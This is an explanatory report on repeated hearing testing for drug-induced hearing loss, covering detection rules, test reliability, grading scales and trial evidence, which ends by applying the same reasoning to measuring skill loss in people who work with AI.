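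ASHA's committee knew that its rule would flag some unharmed patients, but wrote that "the occasional false-positive identification is preferable" to a method that might delay detection. *Serial monitoring of the audiogram in hearing conservation using Gaussian processes* (McMillan, DeBacker and colleagues, 2024) suggests that cancer clinics may want a very low false alarm rate, so that doctors don't withhold life-saving drugs, while employers monitoring noise damage can tolerate a higher one. Both positions can make sense, because a false alarm does less harm if it leads to a retest and a conversation with the doctor than if it leads straight to a lower dose.

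### Testing the rule on patients whose drugs were harmless

Konrad-Martin and colleagues (2010) measured how well different rules tell a real hearing shift from test variation. They compared 78 ears of 41 patients on cisplatin with 53 ears of 28 hospital patients on antibiotics that do not harm the ear. The second group was a good comparison because these patients were also ill and had similar ages, hearing and test schedules, and any rise in their thresholds was not caused by drug damage to the ear.

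The team tested pitches in each person's sensitive range, once early in treatment and once at the end, by which time every cisplatin patient had received at least 350 mg in total. It formed 36 possible rules by varying the size of the rise in hearing threshold (5, 10, 15 or 20 dB), the number of adjacent pitches that had to show it (one, two or three) and the spacing between pitches (a sixth, a third or half of an octave).

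The team compared the rules using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. For each rule, it calculated the share of cisplatin ears flagged (the detection rate) and the share of antibiotic ears flagged (the false alarm rate). Requiring a larger rise lowers both rates. Plotting one rate against the other as the required rise changes gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well that type of rule separates the two groups. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen cisplatin ear has a bigger shift than a randomly chosen antibiotic ear, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The team also looked for the rule with the highest detection rate that kept false alarms near 5%.

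At the final test, thresholds had risen by an average of 10.5 dB in the cisplatin group and fallen by 0.2 dB in the other group. The best rule overall was ASHA's second criterion, a rise of at least 10 dB at two or more adjacent pitches, with pitches tested in sixth-octave steps. With the wider half-octave steps used in ordinary clinics, the best rule was a rise of at least 15 dB at any one pitch.

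The early test was much less informative, perhaps because the drug had done little damage yet. Average shifts differed only slightly between the groups, and the best rules required a change at only one pitch. An early flag is weaker evidence of damage than a late one, even when the rise is the same size. Suppose a rule catches 80% of damaged patients and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If 10 patients in 100 have damage at the early test, the rule flags 8 of them and four or five unharmed patients, so about a third of the flags are false. If 60 have damage at the final test, it flags 48 of them and 2 others, so one flag in 25 is false.

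McMillan and DeBacker's team points out that there is no gold standard for this kind of injury, meaning no independent test that would show which patients the drug has harmed. Konrad-Martin's team therefore treated every cisplatin ear as damaged. Some probably weren't, and a rule that correctly left those ears unflagged was scored as missing damage. The detection rates are likely too low as a result, but the false alarm rates don't have this problem. Picking the best of 36 rules and scoring it on the same ears has the opposite effect and makes that rule look better than it is. Most of the patients were veterans, so the result may not apply to children.

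### How much two tests of the same ear differ

A rule can also come directly from measurements of test variation. Imagine testing someone with stable hearing many times. The results scatter around the person's true threshold, and the standard deviation of that scatter is the standard error of measurement. A shift is the difference between two tests, each with its own error, so shifts scatter more widely than single results, by a factor of √2. *Reference ranges for clinical electrophysiology of vision* gives the resulting formula for eye tests, and it works equally well for ears:

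smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

In someone with stable hearing, 95% of shifts will be smaller than this value. The factor 1.96 allows for changes in both directions. If only rises in threshold count, as in drug monitoring, a factor of 1.64 gives a 5% false alarm rate.

In *AMTAS™ and user-operated smartphone research application audiometry*, people tested their own hearing twice with a phone app. The standard deviation of the difference between the two tests was 4.1 dB at 1 kHz and 5.8 dB at 0.25 kHz. These figures already include the factor √2. The smallest detectable change is therefore 8 dB at 1 kHz and 11.4 dB at 0.25 kHz, or 9.5 dB at 0.25 kHz if only rises count. ASHA's 10 dB criterion is close to these limits, so it would give false alarms fairly often at a single pitch. Requiring the rise at a second, adjacent pitch prevents many of them. A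 20 dB rise is more than three standard deviations even at 0.25 kHz, which explains why ASHA accepts it at a single pitch.

Hearing thresholds are less repeatable above 8 kHz, where damage usually shows first. *MRI noise and auditory health* followed volunteers through many brain scans and found threshold rises of 10 to 20 dB above 8 kHz, compared with 10 to 15 dB at ordinary pitches. Scanner noise may have caused some of the rises, but it can't explain why some thresholds above 8 kHz improved, which suggests that the test is less stable there. A fixed 10 dB rule will therefore give more false alarms above 8 kHz than at ordinary pitches.

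McMillan, Reavis and colleagues (2013), in *The statistical basis for serial monitoring in audiology*, compared several ways of setting limits on normal change between tests. They measured otoacoustic emissions twice in 32 healthy people, 19 to 29 days apart, and calculated the range that should contain 90% of changes in healthy ears. One method took the middle 90% of the observed changes. With so few people, this gave the widest and least precise limits. Methods that assumed a bell curve, including the standard error of measurement, gave very similar limits.

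The team then applied each set of limits to 18 patients who had received 120 to 200 mg of cisplatin. The method that detected the most changes corrected for regression to the mean, which is the tendency for an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one. If a person's baseline is unusually good, part of that is probably luck, and the next result will tend to be worse even if their hearing has not changed. The correction predicts the second result from the first instead of assuming the two will be equal.

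For audiograms, the correction for regression to the mean may often be small. Suppose true thresholds at a given pitch vary between people with a standard deviation of 15 dB, and the standard error of measurement is 4 dB. Someone whose baseline is 20 dB better than average should test about 1.3 dB worse next time, on average, which is much less than the usual 5 dB step. The effect grows as the test becomes less reliable.

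### Six visits and one baseline

A 5% false alarm rate applies to each test, so the chance of at least one false alarm rises with repeated testing. Suppose patients with stable hearing each have six follow-up tests, and each test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of having no false alarms is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so about 26% of these patients would have at least one.

Requiring a retest to confirm a shift reduces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of falsely showing a shift, and the retest is independent of the first test, both will be wrong at a given visit 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Over six visits, the chance of at least one confirmed false alarm is about 1.5%.

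But the visits are not independent, because the audiologist compares all of them with the same baseline. If the standard error of measurement is 4 dB, a rule with a 5% false alarm rate at one pitch flags rises above 9.3 dB. A patient whose baseline was exactly right has a 1% chance of a false alarm at each visit. If a patient's baseline was by chance 8 dB better than her true threshold, a typical later result looks 8 dB worse than baseline, and her chance of a false alarm is 37% at every visit. A retest the next morning doesn't correct this error, because it uses the same baseline. Assuming that errors follow a bell curve with the same spread at every test, the totals for six visits are as follows.

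| Share of unharmed patients with at least one false alarm | Independent comparisons | One shared baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No retest | 26% | 19% |
| Confirming retest at each visit | 1.5% | 5% |

Sharing a baseline lowers the total when there is no retest, because the false alarms are concentrated in the same few people, but it more than triples the total when there is one. The retest is still worth doing, though it removes fewer false alarms than you would expect from simple multiplication. A baseline error in the opposite direction lasts just as long. If a patient was tired at baseline and tested 8 dB worse than her true threshold, a real loss of 15 dB will look like 7 dB at every later visit, and no retest will reveal it.

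The direct remedy is to average several baseline tests. Lund, Petersen and Fraser (2019), in *A dynamic reference change value model applied to ongoing assessment*, average the first four results of repeated laboratory measurements, such as blood tests. In the hearing example, averaging four baseline tests would lower the limit from 9.3 to 7.4 dB without raising the false alarm rate at a single visit, and averaging two would lower it to 8.1 dB. Cisplatin patients seldom have time for four tests before the first dose, and a test after it might already include damage, but a second test on another day before treatment would sometimes be possible.

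Another remedy is to require a larger change as the number of tests grows. Lund, Petersen and colleagues (2015), in *Calculation of limits for significant bidirectional changes*, simulated series of up to 20 results from healthy people, compared each result with the first, and calculated how wide the limits must be to keep the total false alarm rate at 5% or 1%. However, with wider limits, real damage takes longer to detect.

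Testing several pitches also raises the chance of a false alarm within a single visit. McMillan and DeBacker's team considered a standard audiogram of seven pitches in each ear. If each of the 14 thresholds had its own 90% limits and the errors were independent, 77% of patients with stable hearing would have at least one result outside them. The team's method predicts the whole follow-up audiogram from the patient's baseline, age and sex, and widens the limits until nine out of ten audiograms from unchanged ears fall entirely inside. This is a sound way to handle many pitches, and it also corrects for regression to the mean. However, the paper demonstrates the method on four cases and doesn't measure its accuracy. The one-in-ten false alarm rate also still applies to each follow-up separately.

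Researchers can also measure the total false alarm rate instead of calculating it. *Detecting Changes in Retinal Function* used 12 visual field tests from each of 30 eyes, taken within a period too short for the eyes to get worse. Shuffling the order of the tests produced 90,000 artificial series with no real decline, so any decline that a rule found was a false alarm. The method doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve, and it would suit any repeated test with a stable comparison group, including tests of people who use AI.

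### Detecting a change and grading its severity

The ASHA rule detects a change in hearing but doesn't measure how severe the change is. A threshold rise from 0 to 10 dB at 11.2 and 12.5 kHz meets the rule, and so does a rise from 30 to 50 dB at 2 kHz, which may make conversation difficult. Clinics use grading scales to measure severity. According to *What Are the Current Audiological Practices for Ototoxicity Assessment and Management*, South Africa's national guideline is to look for a shift with the ASHA criteria first and then grade it. Seven of the 31 audiologists in that paper's survey did no grading.

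Cancer doctors mostly use the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), the US National Cancer Institute's scale for all kinds of side effects. It normally grades hearing by the change from baseline. In the South African version, grade 1 is an average rise of 15 to 25 dB over two or more neighbouring pitches in at least one ear, and grade 4 is profound loss in both ears. Two scales for children, Brock and the International Society of Pediatric Oncology's SIOP Boston, ignore the baseline and grade current hearing. Clemens, Brooks and colleagues (2019) also used CTCAE to grade current hearing in *A comparison of the Muenster, SIOP Boston, Brock, Chang and CTCAEv4.03 ototoxicity scales*, because many of the children had no baseline.

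| Grade | Brock | SIOP Boston | CTCAE, as Clemens and colleagues used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 40 dB at all pitches | 20 dB or less at all pitches | Below 20 dB at all pitches |
| 1 | 40 dB or more at 8 kHz | Above 20 dB at pitches over 4 kHz | Above 20 dB at 8 kHz |
| 2 | 40 dB or more from 4 kHz up | Above 20 dB from 4 kHz up | Above 20 dB from 4 kHz up |
| 3 | 40 dB or more from 2 kHz up | Above 20 dB at 2 or 3 kHz | Above 20 dB from 3 kHz up |
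| 4 | 40 dB or more from 1 kHz up | Above 40 dB from 2 kHz up | 50 dB or more from 1 kHz up |

Brock's grades rise as hearing loss spreads down towards the pitches of speech, which makes them useful for deciding who needs hearing aids or help at school. They are less useful for early warning. The hypothetical throat cancer patient, whose threshold at 8 kHz rose from 65 to 90 dB over three doses, would be grade 1 both before and after treatment, as long as her threshold at 4 kHz stayed below 40 dB. A child whose thresholds all rose from 0 to 35 dB would stay at grade 0.

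*Report on hearing loss in oncology* (Schultz, Goffi-Gomez and colleagues, 2015) shows how much the choice of scale matters. It applies four definitions to the same 31 people, aged 7 to 66, who had hearing tests before and after taking cisplatin.

| Definition | People with hearing loss, out of 31 |
|---|---|
| Average threshold at 0.5, 1 and 2 kHz above 20 dB | 9 (29%) |
| CTCAE | 12 (38%) |
| ASHA rule | 17 (54%) |
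| Brock, grade 1 or higher | 19 (61%) |

Only four people had hearing loss by all four definitions. The average does worst because it leaves out every pitch above 2 kHz. Brock's scale found more cases than the ASHA rule even though it ignores anything below 40 dB, probably because it also counts hearing loss from before treatment. One person had Brock's worst grade but no shift under the ASHA rule, so the cisplatin had apparently done little or nothing to that person's hearing. The paper calls Brock's scale the most sensitive of the four, but the benchmark was whether a patient's thresholds exceeded 25 dB, which also ignores the baseline.

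In larger groups, too, the measured rate of hearing loss depends on the scale. Clemens and colleagues graded the latest audiograms of 654 children, and the share with a loss likely to interfere with daily communication was 40% on Brock's scale, 48% on SIOP Boston and 59% on the more detailed Muenster scale from Germany. In a Children's Oncology Group study of 284 patients, The ASCO Post reports, 40 to 56% had some ototoxicity depending on the scale, and SIOP's scale detected it earliest, ahead even of the ASHA rule. Clemens and colleagues, however, detected it earliest with the Muenster scale. Which scale detects loss first depends on the children's hearing at the start and on which pitches the clinic tests. In *Ototoxicity Associated with Antineoplastic Agents in the Pediatric Population*, Wojno, Cichy and colleagues (2026) warn that differences between published rates may reflect the scale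 as well as the patients.

### A rule that flagged every patient

In *Cisplatin-associated ototoxicity*, Paken, Govender and colleagues (2022) followed 80 South African women with cervical cancer (median age 52). An audiologist tested them at baseline, after three cycles of cisplatin, and one, three and six months after treatment. After three cycles, all 80 had a significant shift under the ASHA rule, but only three had any hearing loss under CTCAE grading. The CTCAE count kept rising at later tests.

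| CTCAE grade | After three cycles | 1 month after treatment | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 77 | 50 | 30 | 13 |
| Grade 1 | 3 | 25 | 39 | 47 |
| Grade 2 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Grade 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 11 |

The two results at the first follow-up differ largely because they cover different pitches. According to *Effects of neoadjuvant immunotherapy on hearing*, most of the change was above 8 kHz, and CTCAE covers only 1 to 8 kHz, so both results can be correct. The study had no untreated group, so some of the 80 shifts may have been due to chance, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain why every woman was flagged.

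The ASHA flags did not help predict which women would develop a graded hearing loss. At least 64 women had no CTCAE grade after three cycles but had one by six months, and the ASHA rule had flagged all of them beforehand. But it had also flagged the 13 who still had no grade at six months. A flagged woman had an 84% chance of a graded loss by then, the same as the average for the whole group, so a doctor could have made the same prediction from the prescription alone.

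The flag also didn't show who would do worst. After three cycles every woman had one, including the 11 who reached grade 3 and the 47 who stayed at grade 1. Doctors who changed treatment in response to a flag would have changed it for everyone, including many women whose hearing for speech was never in much danger. Even at six months, word recognition was abnormal in only about 1% of the right ears and 3% of the left ears in which audiometry showed damage. These live-voice tests are crude, but they suggest that most of the women could still follow clear speech.

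A result like this is more useful for the group than for the individual. If nearly everyone on a treatment has damage by the third cycle, clinicians have reason to warn all patients about noise from the first day, and to consider protecting all of them, without waiting for a test. To tell patients apart, the audiologist needs details that a yes-or-no rule discards, such as how many decibels each woman lost, how far down in pitch the loss had spread, and how quickly. A stricter cut-off would also separate them, though it would flag some later. Paken's team had the audiograms to try this but reported only whether each woman met the rule.

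## What is done after a shift, and whether it helps patients

A confirmed shift means the drug is probably damaging the patient's ears. Hair cells don't grow back, so the result is useful only if someone then protects the remaining hearing or helps the patient cope with the loss. Doctors do this less often than the testing guidelines assume, and there is little evidence on whether tested patients hear better afterward than untested ones.

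### Possible responses and their costs

| Response | What it can achieve | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower or delay the cisplatin dose | Less further damage | May weaken the treatment of the cancer |
| Switch to carboplatin, a related platinum drug | A lower risk of hearing loss (about 14% of patients, against 49% on cisplatin) | Carboplatin works less well against some cancers |
| Stop the aminoglycoside | Removes the cause, though hearing can worsen for up to six months afterwards | The infection may return or spread if no other antibiotic works |
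| Fit hearing aids, or cochlear implants for severe loss | Makes speech easier to hear | Expense, stigma and continued difficulty in noisy places |
| Warn the patient | The patient can avoid loud noise, and family or school can adapt | Some time and worry |

The percentages are pooled estimates cited in *Prevention and management of hearing loss in patients receiving ototoxic medications*. They come from different groups of patients, so the difference between the two drugs is approximate.

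Lowering the dose or switching drugs can reduce the chance of curing the cancer. Horwich, Sleijfer and colleagues compared cisplatin with carboplatin in a 1997 trial of 598 men with testicular cancer that had spread but had a good outlook. After a year, 91% of the men whose drug combination included cisplatin were free of treatment failure, compared with 77% of those who received carboplatin instead. Three-year survival was 97% with cisplatin and 90% with carboplatin. Few patients would accept that difference to keep their high-pitched hearing. *Otoprotection in Children Treated for Cancer* (2026) also rejects simple dose reduction for children, because it may jeopardise control of the tumour and because platinum already in the cochlea can continue to cause damage.

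The conflict is less severe for some other cancers. Santucci, Garber and colleagues (2021), in *Insight into the current practice of ototoxicity monitoring during cisplatin therapy*, cite trials in which lower-dose regimens caused less harm and worked about as well for certain groups of patients. Where a gentler regimen works equally well, doctors have reason to give it to everyone from the first dose, regardless of hearing test results. Those results matter most when the gentler treatment carries a small extra risk that a patient would accept only if their hearing were in real danger.

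Hearing aids don't interfere with cancer treatment, but they only amplify sound. Most work well only below 4 kHz, so they do little for early damage at higher pitches. An adult can usually wait until treatment ends to get them. Early detection matters more for a toddler who is learning to speak and needs to hear consonants clearly. Researchers are still measuring how much hearing aids help after platinum chemotherapy. The protocol for a French pilot trial, *Comparative Study of the Quality of Life of Patients With Ototoxicity*, randomly assigns patients to standard care with or without hearing aids.

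### The 2021 trial in veterans

The most direct evidence on whether monitoring helps comes from a randomised trial that Konrad-Martin and colleagues published in 2021. It included 46 patients on cisplatin at a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital. One group screened their own hearing with an automated test in the infusion unit. The other group had usual care, a referral to the audiology clinic for a full test before each dose.

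In the screening programme, 83% of patients completed the recommended tests. The team referred everyone in the other group for testing too, but only one of those patients had a test before every dose. Mehta and colleagues also achieved high attendance by testing patients on the cancer unit, so location probably matters a great deal to people who are ill and already have many appointments.

The extra tests made no visible difference to the patients' hearing. Similar shares of the screening and usual-care groups had hearing shifts, and patients in both groups gave similar ratings of how much hearing trouble affected their lives. Doctors changed the dose because of hearing tests for one patient in each group. Estimated two-year survival risk did not differ significantly between the groups. About half of each group took up the recommended help for hearing loss (46% with screening, 50% with usual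 care).

The trial was too small to show whether monitoring saves hearing. According to its registry entry, the VA Office of Research and Development's *Randomized Trial Comparison of Ototoxicity Monitoring Programs (COMP-VA)*, the researchers planned to recruit 320 veterans on cisplatin but enrolled 47. If half of patients lose hearing under usual care, a trial with 23 people in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit only if monitoring cuts that share to about one in eight. With 320 people in total, the trial would have had the same chance of detecting a cut to about one in three.

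The usual-care group also had more testing than most patients get. To measure outcomes, the researchers planned hearing tests for both groups at the start, after five weeks and after a year. For ethical reasons, they shared the results with the patients and their cancer doctors. A patient who never visited the audiology clinic could therefore still learn about a hearing loss, possibly during treatment. The trial compared frequent testing with occasional testing, so it can't show how either compares with no testing.

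The number of dose changes may be more informative than the hearing results, because monitoring can't prevent damage during treatment if the treatment stays the same. Each group had only one dose change, so the extra tests could hardly have protected anyone's hearing, and a larger trial with equally few changes would probably have found little benefit too. The doctors may have been right to continue, since many of their patients had cancers that cisplatin could cure.

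Sharing the research results may have helped patients in another way. Konrad-Martin's team suggests that so many patients sought help because they knew about their hearing loss and VA audiology services cost them little. At a hospital in St Louis, by contrast, only 39 of 156 patients prescribed a hearing aid got one. The two hospitals differ in many ways, but low cost and a clear test result could plausibly explain part of the gap.

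### How few patients get the tests

In routine practice, most adults on cisplatin never have the series of hearing tests that guidelines recommend. Santucci and colleagues reviewed the records of 379 patients at the University of California (UC) Davis Medical Center. Doctors ordered a hearing test for 24% of them before treatment and for only 4.5% during it. No patient had tests before, during and after treatment. Doctors ordered baseline tests most often for patients with head and neck cancer (57%), perhaps because many of them were already seeing ear, nose and throat specialists. None of the 74 patients with gynaecological cancers had a baseline test.

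The VA figures are similar. *Identifying Gaps and Opportunities to Improve Ototoxicity Management in Veterans With Cancer* (Lacey, Clark and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,643 veterans who received cisplatin or a related drug between 2015 and 2019. Only 7.6% saw an audiologist between a month before their first dose and a year after it. Among the 8,702 who received cisplatin, the most harmful of these drugs to hearing, 9.6% had two or more visits, the minimum needed to compare a result with a baseline. A few hospitals saw half or more of their patients, so higher rates are possible.

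Children have more tests than adults, but many still miss some. In *Audiological monitoring in Swiss childhood cancer patients*, 43% of the 185 children who had received platinum drugs or high-dose radiation to the head had tests before, during and after treatment. Even hospitals that follow a protocol may test too seldom. Oncology Nursing News' *Audiological Monitoring May Be Necessary in Very Young Children Receiving Cisplatin Treatment* quotes researchers who warn that many protocols require a test only every second cycle, which can delay a dose reduction.

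Lacey's team also surveyed 36 VA cancer doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Almost all (97%) thought patients on cisplatin needed some hearing monitoring, and 68% believed their own patients usually got it, but only 36% said they consistently referred patients to audiology. Respondents mentioned long waits for appointments and too few staff, and some doubted the tests were needed. One pointed to "inadequate data" on whether monitoring works.

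The survey also suggests that many of these staff don't think of hearing tests as a guide to dosing. Asked which cisplatin testing schedules would give useful results, 79% chose tests at the beginning and end of treatment, which can't guide the doses in between, and 18% chose a test before each dose. Yet when asked about a patient with a confirmed shift and a tumour that was responding well, 31 of 34 said they would consider a different drug. People who answer a survey about hearing loss probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and those who would consider a change might not make it. The veterans' trial, with two dose changes among 46 patients, is better evidence of what doctors do.

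### When hearing loss did change the treatment

Romano, Rivetti and colleagues (2023), in *Early and Long-Term Ototoxicity Noted in Children Due to Platinum Compounds*, followed 53 children at a children's cancer unit in Rome who had a hearing test before every chemotherapy cycle. The unit's rules required doctors to switch a child from cisplatin to carboplatin if the child developed hearing loss above grade 2 on the SIOP Boston scale. The doctors switched six of the 29 children who received cisplatin.

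Five of those six finished treatment at grade 4, the worst on the scale, and the sixth finished at grade 2. The rule probably came into effect too late, because by grade 3 the loss has already reached the pitches of speech, and the hospital didn't test above 8 kHz. The switch may still have prevented worse damage within grade 4, but the study had no comparison group of similar children who stayed on cisplatin.

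Acting on the earliest shift would create a different problem, because it would have changed every woman's treatment in Paken and colleagues' study. A useful rule would need to fall between the two, for example by acting when damage is spreading quickly towards the speech range. None of these studies tested such a rule.

Switching drugs also can't remove the platinum already in the ear. Seventeen of the Rome children had hearing loss when treatment ended. Five years later 31 did, including 14 whose hearing had been normal at the end of treatment. Radiotherapy and aminoglycosides were both associated with this late worsening, so retained platinum was probably not the only cause.

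At UC Davis, more patients had their treatment changed after reporting hearing problems than were referred for a hearing test. Of 91 patients who reported hearing loss or tinnitus during treatment, 13 had a change of dose, six had a change of drug and six stopped chemotherapy. Doctors referred only 15 of the 91 for a test, so at least ten of the 25 changes involved no referral. The records don't establish that hearing was the reason for each change. If it was, some patients may have received weaker cancer treatment without a test to confirm that their hearing had changed. A test could have helped these patients if it showed that their hearing was stable and the full dose could continue.

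Changing treatment is easier in tuberculosis when another drug can replace the harmful one. *Prevention and management of hearing loss in patients receiving ototoxic medications* reports that South African programmes prevented severe hearing loss by acting on early shifts, while keeping treatment success relatively high. Results were less encouraging in a Cape Town community programme described in *A longitudinal community-based ototoxicity monitoring programme and treatment effects for drug-resistant tuberculosis*. Testers told the doctor about each significant shift and retested the patient every two weeks until hearing was stable, yet about half of the patients still had a significant shift by the end of treatment. The programme planned monthly tests for the first six months, but patients had one about every two months on average. Many of the shifts may have been mild, and without a comparison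 group we can't tell how many severe losses the programme prevented.

### Lead-time bias

Even a testing programme that helps nobody can appear to delay hearing loss. Suppose two patients suffer identical damage from the same drug. Both would first notice a problem in week 20, and both need a hearing aid in week 32. One has regular tests, which detect a shift in week 8, while the other has none and sees a doctor in week 20. The tested patient managed without a hearing aid for 24 weeks after detection, and the untested patient for only 12. But they needed hearing aids in the same week, so testing found the damage earlier without preserving any hearing. This error is called lead-time bias, and it affects any comparison that measures time from detection.

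Researchers can avoid it by counting from the first dose and testing everyone at the same fixed times, as the veterans' trial did. They should also compare all patients offered monitoring with all those not offered it, including people with no detected shift. Random assignment is best, because patients who attend every appointment may differ in other ways from those who don't.

A sensitive test can also detect changes that would never have become a problem, which makes the average outcome among detected cases look better. In Paken's study, 13 women had no graded hearing loss at six months. If a clinic had lowered their doses, it might have wrongly concluded that the change saved their hearing.

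### Protecting hearing from the first dose

Doctors can also protect hearing without waiting for a shift. Sodium thiosulfate, a sulphur compound, binds the platinum in cisplatin and makes it harmless. It could protect the tumour in the same way, so doctors give it about six hours after cisplatin, when the cisplatin has had time to work.

Brock, Maibach and colleagues (2018), in *Sodium Thiosulfate for Protection from Cisplatin-Induced Hearing Loss*, randomly assigned 109 children with hepatoblastoma, a liver cancer, to cisplatin with or without sodium thiosulfate. When the children were old enough for a reliable hearing test, 33% of those given the drug had hearing loss, compared with 63% of the others. Three-year survival was 98% with the drug and 92% without it. Only six children died, so the trial could have missed a modest effect on survival, but there was no sign of harm.

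A second trial, reported by Freyer, Chen and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of sodium thiosulfate versus observation on development of cisplatin-induced hearing loss*, covered children with several kinds of cancer. Four weeks after the last cisplatin dose, 28.6% of those given sodium thiosulfate had developed hearing loss, compared with 56.4% of the others. But *Cisplatin-Induced Hearing Loss, Oxidative Stress, and Antioxidants as a Therapeutic Strategy* reports that among children whose cancer had already spread widely, those who received the drug had significantly lower three-year survival. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the difference may partly reflect chance. Doctors generally avoid the drug in such cases because the possible harm is serious.

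In September 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration approved sodium thiosulfate for children aged one month and older whose solid tumours had not spread. The FDA's notice (2022) gives less impressive results than the published papers. For the hepatoblastoma trial, it reports hearing loss rates of 39% with the drug and 68% without it, apparently counting children with no final hearing test as having lost hearing. In the second trial, the rates among the 77 children whose cancer had not spread were 44% and 58%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The evidence is therefore strong for hepatoblastoma and weaker for the other tumours covered by the approval.

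Thiosulfate often causes vomiting and can disturb the levels of salts in the blood. Around a third of the children who received it in the trials still lost hearing, so children given the drug need hearing tests too. No drug is approved to prevent this hearing loss in adults. *Otoprotection in Children Treated for Cancer* describes experiments in which researchers injected thiosulfate through the eardrum, which keeps most of it away from the tumour. In one early trial in adults, researchers treated one ear and put a placebo in the other. Ears treated with the higher of two strengths lost less hearing than those given the placebo.

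Hearing tests are also useful for evaluating protective drugs such as sodium thiosulfate. Doctors give it from the first dose of cisplatin, so they don't use a child's test results to decide whether to give it. But researchers could not have shown that it works without repeatedly testing groups of children. In children with cancer, hearing tests may have prevented more damage by establishing this drug's value than by prompting changes to individual patients' doses.

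### Replacing the injectable tuberculosis drugs

For drug-resistant tuberculosis, the main remedy was to stop using the harmful drugs. Until 2018, the standard treatment included months of injections with kanamycin, amikacin or capreomycin, even though up to half of patients lost hearing and there was only weak evidence that the injections improved cure rates. Patients campaigned against the injections for years. Meanwhile, new drugs became available, especially bedaquiline, a tablet that doesn't appear to damage hearing. It can disturb the heart's rhythm, so patients need ECGs instead of hearing tests.

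In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised against routine use of the injections. In its 2020 guidelines, WHO rejected kanamycin and capreomycin and made amikacin conditional on hearing tests. *Prevention and management of hearing loss in patients receiving ototoxic medications* reports that doctors should use amikacin only after exhausting other options and only where audiometry is available. Most hospitals are less strict with cisplatin, which patients usually receive whether or not anyone can test their hearing. Having an audiometer doesn't guarantee regular tests, as the two-month gaps in Cape Town show.

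The change reached many patients slowly. According to the Cape Town paper, only one in nine people across 36 countries who could have benefited from bedaquiline received it between 2015 and 2019. In a 2019 survey, 17 of 37 countries still used kanamycin or capreomycin. The injections were cheaper to buy than some newer drugs, although monitoring and treating their side effects added to the cost. Some doctors also feared that wider use of the new drugs would breed resistance to them. Patients who get bedaquiline instead of the injections avoid the hearing damage the injections can cause, but those who still receive injections need hearing tests.

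### Heart scans and eye tests

Heart monitoring during anthracycline treatment is a useful comparison. Anthracyclines, such as doxorubicin, are cancer drugs that can weaken the heart, and the risk rises with the total dose. Doctors usually monitor the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. Ultrasound can also measure strain, or how much the heart muscle shortens as it contracts. Strain often worsens before the ejection fraction falls, much as hearing above 8 kHz worsens before hearing for speech.

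The SUCCOUR trial tested whether acting on this earlier sign helps. It randomly assigned 331 patients at increased risk of heart damage to start heart-protecting medicines either when strain worsened by 12% from baseline or only after a clear fall in ejection fraction. Thavendiranathan, Negishi and colleagues published the one-year results in 2021. Ejection fraction, the main outcome, had fallen by about 3 percentage points in both groups. On a secondary measure, though, 5.8% of the strain group had developed significant heart damage, compared with 13.7% of the other group.

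After three years, the apparent benefit had shrunk. Negishi and colleagues reported in 2023 that, among the 255 patients still in the study, ejection fraction had returned almost to its starting level in both groups. Six patients in the strain group and 11 in the other had significant heart damage, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the strain group, 31% had taken heart medicines, compared with 15% in the other. So even when doctors act on an early sign without reducing the cancer treatment, the lasting benefit may be small or absent.

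Vigabatrin is an epilepsy drug that can permanently narrow the field of vision. According to the US label, this happens to 30% or more of patients. The risk increases with dose and length of treatment, and patients often don't notice until the loss is severe. When the FDA approved the drug in 2009, it required a safety programme in which doctors had to document an eye test at the start of treatment and every three months. In 2016 the FDA dropped the documentation requirement, but the label still recommended the tests.

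Some of the difficulties resemble those of hearing tests. Babies with severe epilepsy are among the main users of vigabatrin, and they can't do an ordinary visual field test. Stopping the drug may bring the seizures back. According to the label, some patients will lose a great deal of vision even with frequent tests. Because the programme covered every patient from the start, it had no untested group for measuring how much vision the tests saved. A regulator that wants to know whether compulsory testing works would do better to introduce it in some places before others.

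### Seven conditions for a useful early-warning test

Experience with these drugs suggests seven conditions that repeated testing should meet. These conditions can also be applied to harms that build up with AI use, where redesigning the product would correspond to replacing the drug.

1. The harm grows with exposure. Repeated tests can't give much warning of damage that happens all at once, such as the profound hearing loss that some people with the m.1555A>G variant suffer after a single course of an aminoglycoside.
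2. The harm does not readily reverse. If it heals when exposure stops, waiting for symptoms costs less. Most patients' heart function recovered in SUCCOUR, which may be one reason why earlier detection made so little lasting difference.
3. The affected person notices it late. Otherwise, asking about symptoms would be cheaper and might work just as well.
4. An early sign exists. It must come before the noticeable harm and also predict who will suffer it, which the ASHA flags in Paken's study did not.
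5. The test repeats reliably. Someone who hasn't changed should get nearly the same result each time, or real shifts will be lost among false alarms.
6. A baseline can be had, before exposure or very early in it. Most of the UC Davis patients had none, so a later test could not show how much of their hearing loss was new.
7. Someone can act on the result, and will. This requires a response that does less harm than the damage it prevents, a person responsible for making that decision, and enough time left for it to matter. Monitoring of adults on cisplatin most often fails on this condition, because the safer alternative may cure fewer patients and the doctor may never order the test.

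## Checking for lost skill in people who work with AI

People who hand part of their work to an AI system get less practice at that part. Some may become worse at it without noticing, because the AI keeps the finished work up to standard. To detect the loss, someone has to test how well they do the task with the AI switched off. Repeating the test is worthwhile only if skill loss, like drug damage to the ear, grows with exposure, is hard to reverse, goes unnoticed for a while and has an early sign.

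### Lost, never learned or left unused

People may score poorly without AI for several reasons. An experienced doctor may have lost a skill through lack of practice. A student who let ChatGPT do the exercises may never have learned it. A programmer may still be able to write code by hand but see no reason to do so. Only the doctor's case resembles that of a patient whose hearing is getting worse, and a baseline alone isn't enough to distinguish the three cases.

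| What has happened | Result compared with baseline | What else the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill lost | Lower | Similar people who did not use AI, tested over the same period |
| Skill never acquired | The same or higher | Similar people who learned without AI |
| Skill left unused | Lower, or tasks skipped | A reason to try, such as payment for correct answers |

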